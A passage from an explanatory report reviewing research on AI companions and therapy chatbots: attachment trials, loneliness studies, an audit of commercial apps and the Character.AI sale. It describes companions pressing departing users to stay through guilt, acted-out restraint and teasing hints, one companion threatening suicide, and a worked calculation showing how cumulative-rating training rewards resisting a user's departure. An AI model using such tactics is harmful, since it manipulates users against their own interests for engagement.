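Memory made surprisingly little difference. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember them, people with the memory version averaged 83.6 out of 100 and the others 33.0. But those with the memory version didn't find the AI more likeable or engaging, and their health scores were no different. The researchers suspect that warmth creates an illusion of being known, since even without a memory the relationship-seeking versions seemed 13.2 points more personalised than the avoiding ones. The AI in this trial never used its memory to pursue a goal, whereas Ruth's companion would.

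### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish the pleasure someone takes in an experience (liking) from the drive to seek it out or continue it (wanting). The two usually occur together, but wanting can continue after liking fades, as when somebody keeps scrolling through a feed that stopped being fun an hour ago. In severe addiction, a person may pursue a drug they no longer enjoy.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking after every conversation, by asking how likeable and engaging the AI was. Their main measure of wanting was a weekly rating of the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which they call separation distress. Averaged over the month, on scales from 0 to 100, the relationship-seeking versions differed from the avoiding versions as follows:

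| What participants reported | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| The AI is engaging | +7.4 |
| The AI is likeable | +5.4 |
| The AI is helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.3 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| The AI is more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |

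The relationship-seeking versions' lead in engagingness shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, while those of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19. Helpfulness ratings hardly changed.

Separation distress, by contrast, rose by about 1.9 points a week overall, and faster at higher doses. But the extra rise was small, at less than 3 points over the month between the average relationship-seeking version and the average avoiding one. Most of the overall increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Some of it may have been ordinary sadness that a pleasant routine was ending, which makes separation distress an imperfect measure of wanting.

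The sense of connection and understanding fell by 1.7 points a week, and fell fastest at the higher doses. This makes the growing attachment more worrying than if people had also felt better understood over time, as they might in a friendship. The sense of connection and understanding stayed well above the level for the cold versions, so the warm AI lost part of its initial advantage.

The researchers also sorted individuals by the direction in which each measure moved:

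| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers regard the 23% whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking AI instead of an avoiding one, one more person fell into this group, an increase of about four percentage points. The figure was one in 11, or about nine points, when people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking AI were compared with people who discussed policy debates with an avoiding one. The classification is coarse because it uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose sadness rose by a point counts the same as someone whose sadness doubled. It indicates a change in risk and is not a diagnosis of dependence.

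### The pull of a moderate dose

Engagement, attachment, the sense of the AI as a friend and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a dose of 0.5. At the full dose, when the AI was warmest, people liked it less and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. An AI that claims a childhood or gushes over a stranger may put people off in a similar way.

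A developer could reach the peak unintentionally. If a company made its companion slightly warmer in each release and kept whichever version users preferred, it would stop near the dose that people find most engaging, which in this trial was also the dose at which they became most attached. The median model of 2025 was already more than halfway to that dose.

### What the first day's ratings would have taught a developer

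Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of single conversations. Such ratings, if collected on the first day, when relationship-seeking appeals most, would have overstated the lasting preference for it almost threefold. A developer who trained a companion on them would make it warmer than its users would want a month later.

A developer who waited four weeks would have found a smaller preference for the relationship-seeking versions, but they were still ahead in the last session. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the lead would have disappeared in the seventh week, though the trial ended too early to tell. Some measures would have become more misleading over time. For example, a company that treated users' reluctance to stop as a sign of quality would have seen the relationship-seeking versions pull further ahead each week, while their users enjoyed them less.

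The results therefore depended as much on what participants were asked as on when they were asked. Participants rated both kinds of AI about equally helpful throughout the trial, but their mood after a conversation was 2.5 points better with the relationship-seeking versions than with the avoiding ones. A training reward based on mood at the end of a conversation, like the one in RLVER, would have favoured the relationship-seeking AI, although the mood benefit shrank over the month.

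### Saying goodbye

Because people may misreport their own feelings, the researchers also tested their behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing immediately. The pay was the same either way, so those who said goodbye spent extra time without extra pay.

In the month-long study, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye. They had reported more separation distress than the others (65.6 points against 35.9), which suggests that the weekly question measured a real feeling. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. Some participants will have said goodbye only out of politeness, since people are often polite to computers, but politeness alone would not obviously increase with exposure.

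The test gave only partial support to the idea that relationship-seeking causes attachment. Goodbyes were most common at the moderate dose, but they were also fairly common at the coldest one, so relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions did not differ clearly on average. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other doses. The test did not include the more direct ways companies can influence what happens when a user tries to leave.

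### A change in what people wanted

Before and after the month, participants also rated how likely they were to seek companionship from an AI in future. After adjusting for their initial ratings, those who had talked to a relationship-seeking version ended 5.8 points higher than those who had talked to a relationship-avoiding one. Those who had discussed emotional topics ended 7.5 points higher than those who had debated policy. A single session had no clear effect a month later.

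Carroll and colleagues studied such changes in models and simulations. This trial randomly assigned real people to different AIs, and the AI changed one of their preferences in a way that favoured more contact with AI. Nobody had trained the model to produce this change, but a developer who rewarded a companion for its users' interest in further companionship would be rewarding this kind of influence.

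The relationship-seeking versions also raised participants' impression that AI is conscious by 11 points, and their belief that it really is conscious or has feelings by about 5, although most people still doubted it. The change in belief appeared only with repeated exposure. Someone who thinks her companion has feelings may find it harder to disappoint the companion, so if it urged Ruth to give up the choir, she might agree partly for that reason, and not only because of its arguments. Kirk and colleagues also collected data on whether the AI could influence participants' moral judgements and charitable donations, but they reserved those results for a separate paper.

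### No discernible gain in health

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connectedness. The researchers combined the answers into an emotional health score and a social health score.

Relationship-seeking made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. For emotional health, the estimated effect was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. That interval is narrow enough to rule out all but very small average effects in either direction. For social health, the estimate was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. These are averages, so some people could still have benefited while others got worse.

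People who spent the month talking about their feelings ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy, a difference much too small for any one person to notice. Compared with the group that had a single session, those who talked about their feelings had stayed level, and those who debated policy had improved a little. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may lead people to miss a benefit they could have had from other conversations, without necessarily harming them directly. This explanation relies on comparing the two studies, and people were not randomly assigned between them.

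Like relationship-seeking AI, emotional conversations were more likeable and engaging at first, then lost that appeal. Over the whole month, people rated them 4.3 points less helpful than policy debates, yet their reliance on the AI grew. The gap in reliance between the two topics widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

### How much this says about dependence

Attachment isn't a harm in itself. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that in a good marriage, too, early excitement fades while attachment deepens. They are concerned because attachment in the trial grew without any measurable benefit to health. That fits one part of the definition of dependence, reliance without matching benefit. But health questionnaires don't measure every benefit. Of the participants, 93.2% agreed that they had enjoyed the study, and someone may reasonably value ten pleasant minutes a day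 even if their anxiety score doesn't change.

The schedule is a greater limitation, because the researchers paid participants to talk to the AI for a few minutes at set times. The trial therefore can't show how often people would have opened the app by choice, whether they would have cut down on sleep or seeing friends to do so, or whether anyone would have kept using an AI they had stopped enjoying. Kirk and colleagues think that displacement of healthier activities may describe the risk better than addiction does. They add that a study of the general population provides little evidence about people in a mental health crisis.

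The model was also a research chatbot that the participants had not chosen, though this may matter less than it seems. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their perceptions of the two began to converge. Regular users apparently bring expectations from their companions to a new chatbot. People who have never had a companion don't have those expectations, so the finding can't be applied to everyone in the UK trial.

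The results mainly concern the relationship through which a companion would pursue a growth goal. A developer who wanted Ruth to keep up her practice might make the companion moderately warm so that she came back. The trial suggests that she would like it for a while and grow attached to it, but that this alone would not make her healthier. The trial did not test whether a warm companion with a useful programme does better than a cool one with the same programme.

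### Whether companions ease loneliness

Other experiments have found clearer benefits. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes the most favourable, by the business researcher Julian De Freitas and his colleagues. They built a caring chatbot on GPT-3, an early large language model, that remembered the last 40 messages. It reduced loneliness about as much as contact with another person did, and it continued to help when people used it daily for a week. It helped more than people had expected. De Freitas still warned, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, that chatbots aimed at the loneliest groups, the young and the elderly, would need careful prompting and perhaps regulation.

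A two-week trial that included human contact had a different result. Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities: texting another new student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell only among those who texted a person, by around nine per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, and chatting with Sam was no more effective than keeping the journal.

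UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Li suspects that people feel less lonely partly by caring for someone else. If so, making a companion more sympathetic won't solve the problem. The companion would have to let the user give something that mattered to the recipient, and an AI that claimed to need support to make this possible would be inviting attachment under false pretences.

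The experiments may disagree partly because loneliness just after a friendly conversation is a different outcome from loneliness two weeks later. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the student study, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that people feel connected straight after talking to a chatbot, as some of her own earlier work found. She considers this feeling easy to test but weak evidence of lasting benefit. The comparison group also matters. First-year students are surrounded by potential friends, and Dunn thinks a companion might do more for isolated elderly people.

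The student study also offers some reassurance about dependence, at least in that setting. When it ended, students were more likely to keep texting their human partner than to keep talking to the chatbot, Sam.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also ran a four-week trial in 2025, with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. They varied whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether conversations were open-ended, personal or non-personal. The voice versions at first seemed better than text at easing loneliness, but that advantage shrank among heavy users. The MIT Media Lab reports that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy use. This seems to conflict with the UK trial, in which emotional topics produced more reliance than policy debates did. The two teams used different questions and impersonal topics, so it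 remains unclear how the subject of a conversation affects attachment.

In the OpenAI–MIT trial, people who talked for longer each day had worse outcomes, as did those who became attached easily or who saw the AI as a potential friend. These links are weaker evidence than the randomised comparisons. People chose how much to talk beyond what the trial required, and someone who was becoming lonelier might well have talked more. The researchers say the links are not causal.

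### A year of ordinary use

In the longest study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. Participants chose for themselves whether to use chatbots. Folk and Dunn asked them about loneliness and about social uses of chatbots, such as regular conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions, and looked at which changed first.

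People who felt more emotionally isolated than before tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased this use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected also turned to chatbots, but greater use did not predict a later loss of connection.

The finding that chatbot use came before greater isolation depends on a single survey question, and Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory. Dunn suggests that the broader measure reflects a more stable view of oneself, which a chatbot would be slow to change. Alternatively, the single question may have picked up passing moods or chance variation. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.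 Folk and Dunn allowed for major events such as a break-up or a move, but because people chose their own level of use, something the surveys didn't cover, such as a friendship slowly going wrong, could have driven both the chatbot use and the later isolation.

The year-long result is compatible with the UK trial's null result for social health. A harm that takes four months to appear would not show up in four weeks, and ten scheduled minutes a day may not affect a person's social life, while unlimited use might. No study yet combines the UK trial's stronger design with the longer study's duration, which is better suited to testing a companion with a year-long goal.

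### Confiding in a companion

People disclose a great deal to AI. In the UK trial, comfort in sharing personal thoughts averaged 68.2 out of 100 across all versions, far above the scores for other signs of attachment. Among friends, confiding usually goes with closeness and well-being. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern among 1,131 American users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Their study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

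Overall, people who used the service more intensively reported higher well-being. People who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, and the difference was larger among those who used it intensively or confided in it more. Greater self-disclosure was associated with lower well-being among companionship users (a regression coefficient of about −0.30) and slightly higher well-being among other users (0.08).

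These data were collected at one time, so they can't show that confiding in a companion makes anyone worse off. The donated chats suggest that people may instead confide more because they are already in distress. Of the conversations with high self-disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. The result for disclosure appeared when the researchers identified companionship users as the 11.8% (roughly 130 people) who named companionship as their main purpose, but it was not statistically clear when they used participants' own descriptions of the relationship. About half of those descriptions contained words such as "friend" or "partner".

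The UK trial gives a rough check because it randomly assigned who talked about personal matters. Those conversations raised comfort with self-disclosure by 6.7 points and left emotional health only very slightly lower than policy debates did. So confiding in an AI for a month probably doesn't cause a large fall in well-being among ordinary adults, although it might among people already in distress.

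Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a companion makes up for having few friends. People with fewer close contacts were more likely to seek companionship from the chatbot, and they had lower well-being. But companionship use was associated with lower well-being to about the same degree whether people had many contacts or few. The survey did not test Stanford HAI's hypothesis of a vicious circle in which isolated users become more isolated. For someone like Ruth, who eats lunch alone, Zhang and colleagues found no sign that a companion makes up for a lack of friends, or that it harms her more than it would a sociable colleague.

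### Practice for a conversation with someone else

Most of these studies tested whether talking to an AI makes people feel less alone. Dunn and two colleagues tried something closer to what Ruth asked for in January. According to the Association for Psychological Science, they asked participants to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half used an AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The AI's encouraging manner, which might have set them up for disappointment, did not affect how they rated the real conversation, even when it went differently from the rehearsal. Dunn thinks preparing helped mainly because participants worked out how to begin.

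## Companion apps that resist being left

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular commercial companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. Five of them put emotional pressure on the user to stay, on average in 37% of replies.

Many people say goodbye to an app before they leave. In records from three chatbots, between 11% and 23% of conversations included a farewell, and on some of them more than half of long conversations did. In the Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025), De Freitas points out that a goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, which tempts a company that earns money from engagement to intervene.

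### Replies to 1,200 goodbyes

The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, play the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times for each app, each time with a new account or conversation, and two people classified the replies.

| App | Replies that pressed the user to stay |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
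| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

They found six tactics. Some replies used more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Claiming that the departure hurts the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% |
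| Pressing for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 19.8% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | An offer to show a selfie | 15.5% |
| Acting out physical restraint | Grabbing the user's arm | 13.4% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on with the conversation | 3.2% |

The largest category is also the mildest, since a friend might say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. A stricter count, limited to claims of hurt and acts of restraint, would include at most about one in eight goodbyes across the five apps.

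Flourish, the app with no such replies, presents itself as a wellness companion. It belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose as well as profit, and was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras. Its results show that a developer can build a supportive companion that lets users leave. But Flourish differs from the other apps in purpose, legal form and income, so its results can't show which difference matters. Business models don't fully explain how the apps behaved, because Chai and PolyBuzz both carried advertisements and sold extras, yet PolyBuzz pressed users to stay more than four times as often as Chai.

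### Why people stayed

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers asked 1,161 US adults to talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie either replied neutrally or used one of five tactics from the apps. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
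| Claiming hurt | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pressing for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Acting out restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hinting at something missed | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The paper's headline figure, a 14-fold increase in engagement, is based on the number of messages, and the neutral group sent very few. The strongest tactic kept people chatting for less than a minute and a half longer. Jessie said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, and many people simply asked what it was. They were also saying goodbye because the researchers had told them to, and someone who needed to leave might have ignored the hint.

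Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, while anger led people to send more messages under all five tactics, often to argue back. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of 250 continued conversations, 75% of participants repeated that they were leaving and 43% replied politely. Guilt had no measurable effect after fifteen minutes of conversation, though it might in a longer relationship. In a second experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

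In a final experiment, another 1,137 people read one of these farewells from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, from 0 to 100. The neutral reply scored 46, the claim of hurt 70 and the act of restraint 74. The hint, which had kept people longest, scored 43, so it did not measurably increase their stated likelihood of leaving the app, although they rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. The HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which summarises the research, adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they suspect an intention to manipulate them.

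A company that compared versions of its companion by retention and complaints would tend to stop it from begging users to stay but keep its hints, because users are least likely to report those.

### Romantic relationships with companions

The audit used new accounts, so it could not show how companions behave after months with the same user. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* reports interviews with 16 young adults from seven countries who were, or had been, in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats in a diary study. The researchers used these accounts to define "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own.

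Several participants described such patterns when they tried to leave or spend time elsewhere. One woman no longer felt she needed her companion after finishing her exams, but its farewell made her doubt whether to delete the app. Another woman's companion would block her after an argument, and winning it back used up her free messages for the day, so she had to pay for more. When a student said he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once "life starts getting better". It presented that outcome as a threat, although a companion meant to help someone grow should welcome it.

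In the most alarming case, a woman wanted to break up with her companion, and it threatened to kill itself. Another user had created the character, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book, so the model may have been acting the part. The threat frightened her either way, and the researchers recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully. Their study can't show how common such behaviour is, because it had only 16 participants, who chose which parts of their chats to share. Interviews with users also can't establish what the developers intended.

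### Grief after an update

Sometimes the company changes the relationship and the user has no say. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play from its app after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with GPT-5, which users found colder. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study by De Freitas and his colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their companion was "gone" or had become someone else. Among the posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also used mental health terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

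An earlier working paper, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), suggests why the reaction was so strong. In one survey, 101 Replika users felt, on average, closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though less close than to a close family member. Another 120 users rated how much they would mourn various losses. Losing Replika scored 64 out of 100, compared with 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet.

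Both surveys recruited from online communities of Replika fans, and Reddit posts are not clinical assessments. Some of the anger may have been ordinary annoyance at losing a paid feature. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concluded that bonds with chatbots can be meaningful but that the evidence doesn't show true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. Still, users who expect to mourn a companion have a reason to stay even if it no longer helps them.

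### Why a growth goal favours keeping the user

A companion can't help Ruth after she has deleted it, so discouraging her from leaving is useful for almost any goal it has for her. AI safety researchers call this an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues because it helps with its other goals.

Some invented numbers show how training could reward this. Suppose that the companion earns Ruth's Sunday rating, r, every week until she leaves and nothing afterwards. If the chance that she leaves after any given week is q, its expected total over a year is

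r × (1 − (1 − q)⁵²) / q.

| What the companion does when she wants to leave | Rating, r | Weekly chance of leaving, q | Expected weeks | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets her go | 60 | 5% | 18.6 | 1,117 |
| Presses her to stay | 55 | 3% | 26.5 | 1,457 |

Pressing Ruth makes every week slightly worse for her but earns the companion 30% more. The calculation would be the same if the rating measured calmness or maturity instead of confidence.

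A growth companion could give more persuasive reasons to stay than the offer of a selfie. Suppose Ruth says she is thinking of stopping, and the companion replies that she tends to withdraw when things get difficult, a habit they have been working on together. It may be right, and a good coach might say the same thing once. But the companion could say this every time she tried to leave, treating her wish to stop as evidence that she still needs help.

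The farewell study doesn't show that any of this has happened. The makers of the five apps that pressed users to stay had commercial reasons to want this, and the apps did it after only four exchanges with a new user, before a long-term goal for that person could have played any part. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour came from training, developers' instructions or something else. The models might have been imitating clingy lovers in romantic fiction. Flourish, which was designed around well-being, was the only app tested that never tried to stop users from leaving.

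A well-meant goal doesn't by itself make a companion resist being left. The argument applies to a companion that training or selection has pushed to maximise a total that stops growing when the user leaves. None of the six apps is known to be such a companion. Peng and colleagues came closest to building one when they trained a chatbot to keep simulated users talking, but their goal was engagement rather than emotional growth.

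### Making departure count as success

A developer could remove much of the incentive by scoring companions on the average weekly rating instead of the total. The companion that lets Ruth leave would then score higher, 60 to 55. But an average over current users is also flawed, because it rises whenever someone who is doing badly quits.

It would be better to assess Ruth in December whether or not she still uses the companion. Leaving would then not in itself count against the companion. But if training had led the companion to predict that she would do better with its help, it would still have a reason to keep her from leaving.

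The most direct remedy is to define the goal as independence. Ruth asked for confidence with people, which the developer could narrow to making her own phone calls at work for two months without rehearsing them in the app. Once she had done that, the companion would have succeeded and could say goodbye. It would gain nothing by keeping her if it earned as much for each remaining week of the year as it would have if she had stayed.

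*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) proposes a companion along these lines. It takes the form of a cloud with a limited lifespan, which the user knows about from the start, and it helps the user practise skills for human relationships before it disappears. The design has not yet been tested in a trial. In the Reddit posts analysed for the paper, people who had ended the relationship themselves showed more closure than people whose companion a company had changed or shut down, though those who chose to leave may already have been less attached.

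Rewarding a companion whenever a user leaves could also teach it to drive people away. Ruth might leave because she can make her own decisions or because the companion has become unbearable, and the app's records would look much the same. To tell the difference, the developer would have to follow up with former users, many of whom wouldn't answer. The company would also be spending money on a system meant to reduce its subscriptions. An open-ended goal such as emotional maturity makes this harder, because nobody can say when Ruth has reached it and no longer needs the companion.

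### Character.AI changes hands

Even if a developer solves these problems, a later owner can change the goal. Character.AI, one of the apps in the farewell study, filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). In December it announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won an auction for its brand, apps and AI models with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The sales still need a judge's approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

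The winning bidder did not exist until 13 November. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI tried to keep its backer secret, but the judge made it name Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Forty-two state attorneys general opposed a sale. They say the data include the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors.

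Character.AI denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says the data will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chats. It also says the platform's buyer will receive no accounts or data of users under 18 and is committed to the existing safety and privacy standards. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that a draft contract for bidders contained none of the nine conditions on user data that the states had asked for. Users may also have expected more privacy than the company could guarantee. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, reports that a chatbot posing as a therapist promised testers that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me".

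Whoever owns both the models and the chat histories can give the companions new instructions or train them towards a new aim, though nothing in these reports suggests that the buyer plans to manipulate anyone. The histories contain the kind of detail that Williams and colleagues' chatbots used to identify easily led users. Replika's users noticed at once when their companions started refusing role-play. If a new owner kept the name, manner and memories of Ruth's companion but trained it to keep subscribers, the change would be much harder for her to notice.

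## Therapy chatbots with a fixed clinical goal

Therapy chatbots provide the best evidence that an AI can improve someone's state of mind over weeks. Their goal is much narrower than the emotional growth some companions promise. Researchers choose a condition such as depression, measure it with an established questionnaire, set an end date, have staff ready to step in, and ask participants to consent to treatment.

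### Therabot

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI. A laboratory at Dartmouth had been developing the chatbot, Therabot, since 2019. Therabot was trained on example dialogues between therapists and patients that drew on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour.

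The researchers recruited 210 US adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks. For the next four weeks, users could still start conversations, but Therabot no longer prompted them.

According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), by the end of the Therabot trial users' symptoms of depression had fallen by 51% on average, symptoms of anxiety by 31%, and concerns about body image and weight by 19%. These falls are measured from users' own starting points, so they include any recovery that would have happened anyway. But users in all three groups improved significantly more than people on a waiting list, at both four and eight weeks. This comparison can't separate the effect of the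 therapy from the effect of having regular, friendly conversations. Heinz and colleagues say that future trials should compare Therabot with another active treatment.

People who used Therabot sent it 260 messages on average and spent about six hours with it, which Dartmouth equates to eight therapy sessions. They rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with a human therapist. The senior author, Nicholas Jacobson, told Dartmouth that the team had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend". In Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), the researchers contrast Therabot with companion chatbots, which they say can be highly engaging but have not been trained or evaluated to treat clinical symptoms.

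During the Therabot trial, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. The trial therefore tested a chatbot supported by a clinical team. Michael Heinz said at the time that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the warning about use without clinicians. It also reports that further trials are under way and that Heinz and Jacobson have founded a company to release Therabot.

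### Larger trials and harder comparisons

A later trial was more than four times as large and included an active treatment for comparison. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list. The programme lasted 12 weeks. Kai runs inside WhatsApp or iMessage, remembers earlier sessions, and combines exercises from CBT and other therapies with open conversation. A second report on the trial, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), gives average scores for 977 students:

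| Measure | Group | Before | After 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0 to 21, lower is better) | Kai | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| | Group therapy | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| | Waiting list | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Well-being (higher is better) | Kai | 54.9 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| | Group therapy | 52.4 | 53.1 | 53.0 |
| | Waiting list | 53.0 | 50.4 | 49.3 |

Kai's users ended about two points less anxious than students on the waiting list, but their scores had fallen by only 0.9 points. More than half of the difference arose because students on the waiting list grew more anxious. Kai may therefore have done more to prevent anxiety from rising during a stressful period than to relieve the anxiety students already had. Most of the difference in well-being came from improvement among Kai's users. Kai also reduced depression compared with the waiting list, though not clearly compared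 with group therapy, and it made no difference to post-traumatic stress.

Group therapy was a weak comparison because it did no better than waiting at reducing anxiety. Its sessions had about 20 students and took 90 minutes a week, while the chatbot Kai was available at any hour. About a third of the students did not complete the final survey.

A small trial suggests that people may not need a specialised therapy chatbot to benefit in the short term. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to a therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT or no treatment for three weeks. On the main depression questionnaire, the therapy app's users improved by 0.47 standard deviations relative to the untreated group, and ChatGPT's users by 0.44. Neither chatbot had a clear effect on scores from a second depression questionnaire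 or from the anxiety and well-being questionnaires. The trial was too small to rule out a useful difference between the two chatbots.

Other results are mixed. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* compared 76 patients waiting for therapy in London's public health service, some of whom received a chatbot called Wysa. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it, although 30 patients dropped out. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis from November 2026, found that CBT chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies, but found no effect on anxiety across eight. Kai's clearest effect on symptoms was on anxiety, so it isn't yet clear what these chatbots treat best.

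### What each limit prevents

Suppose that a clinic diagnosed Ruth with social anxiety in January and gave her a 12-week course with a therapy chatbot. Each limit on the chatbot's goal would make some kinds of drift less likely:

| Limit | What it helps to prevent | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A named condition | The chatbot decides what Ruth's growth should consist of | It flatters her, becomes her only source of calm, or eases her anxiety by changing what she wants |
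| A validated scale | Her rating rises while her symptoms stay the same | Her anxiety falls because she avoids people |
| An end date | She relies on the chatbot indefinitely, or it slowly changes what she wants | It favours quick comfort, or she comes to rely on it within weeks |
| Staff who can intervene | Emergencies and plainly bad replies | Any of the four routes, if each reply looks harmless |
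| Consent to treatment | The chatbot pursues aims she never agreed to | Her wants change after she has consented |

A chatbot that treats a specific condition, such as social anxiety, doesn't need a general theory of how Ruth should live, so it would have less reason to press her about leading a team. But people with social anxiety often avoid things they would like to do, so the chatbot might still mistake her refusal of the promotion for a symptom.

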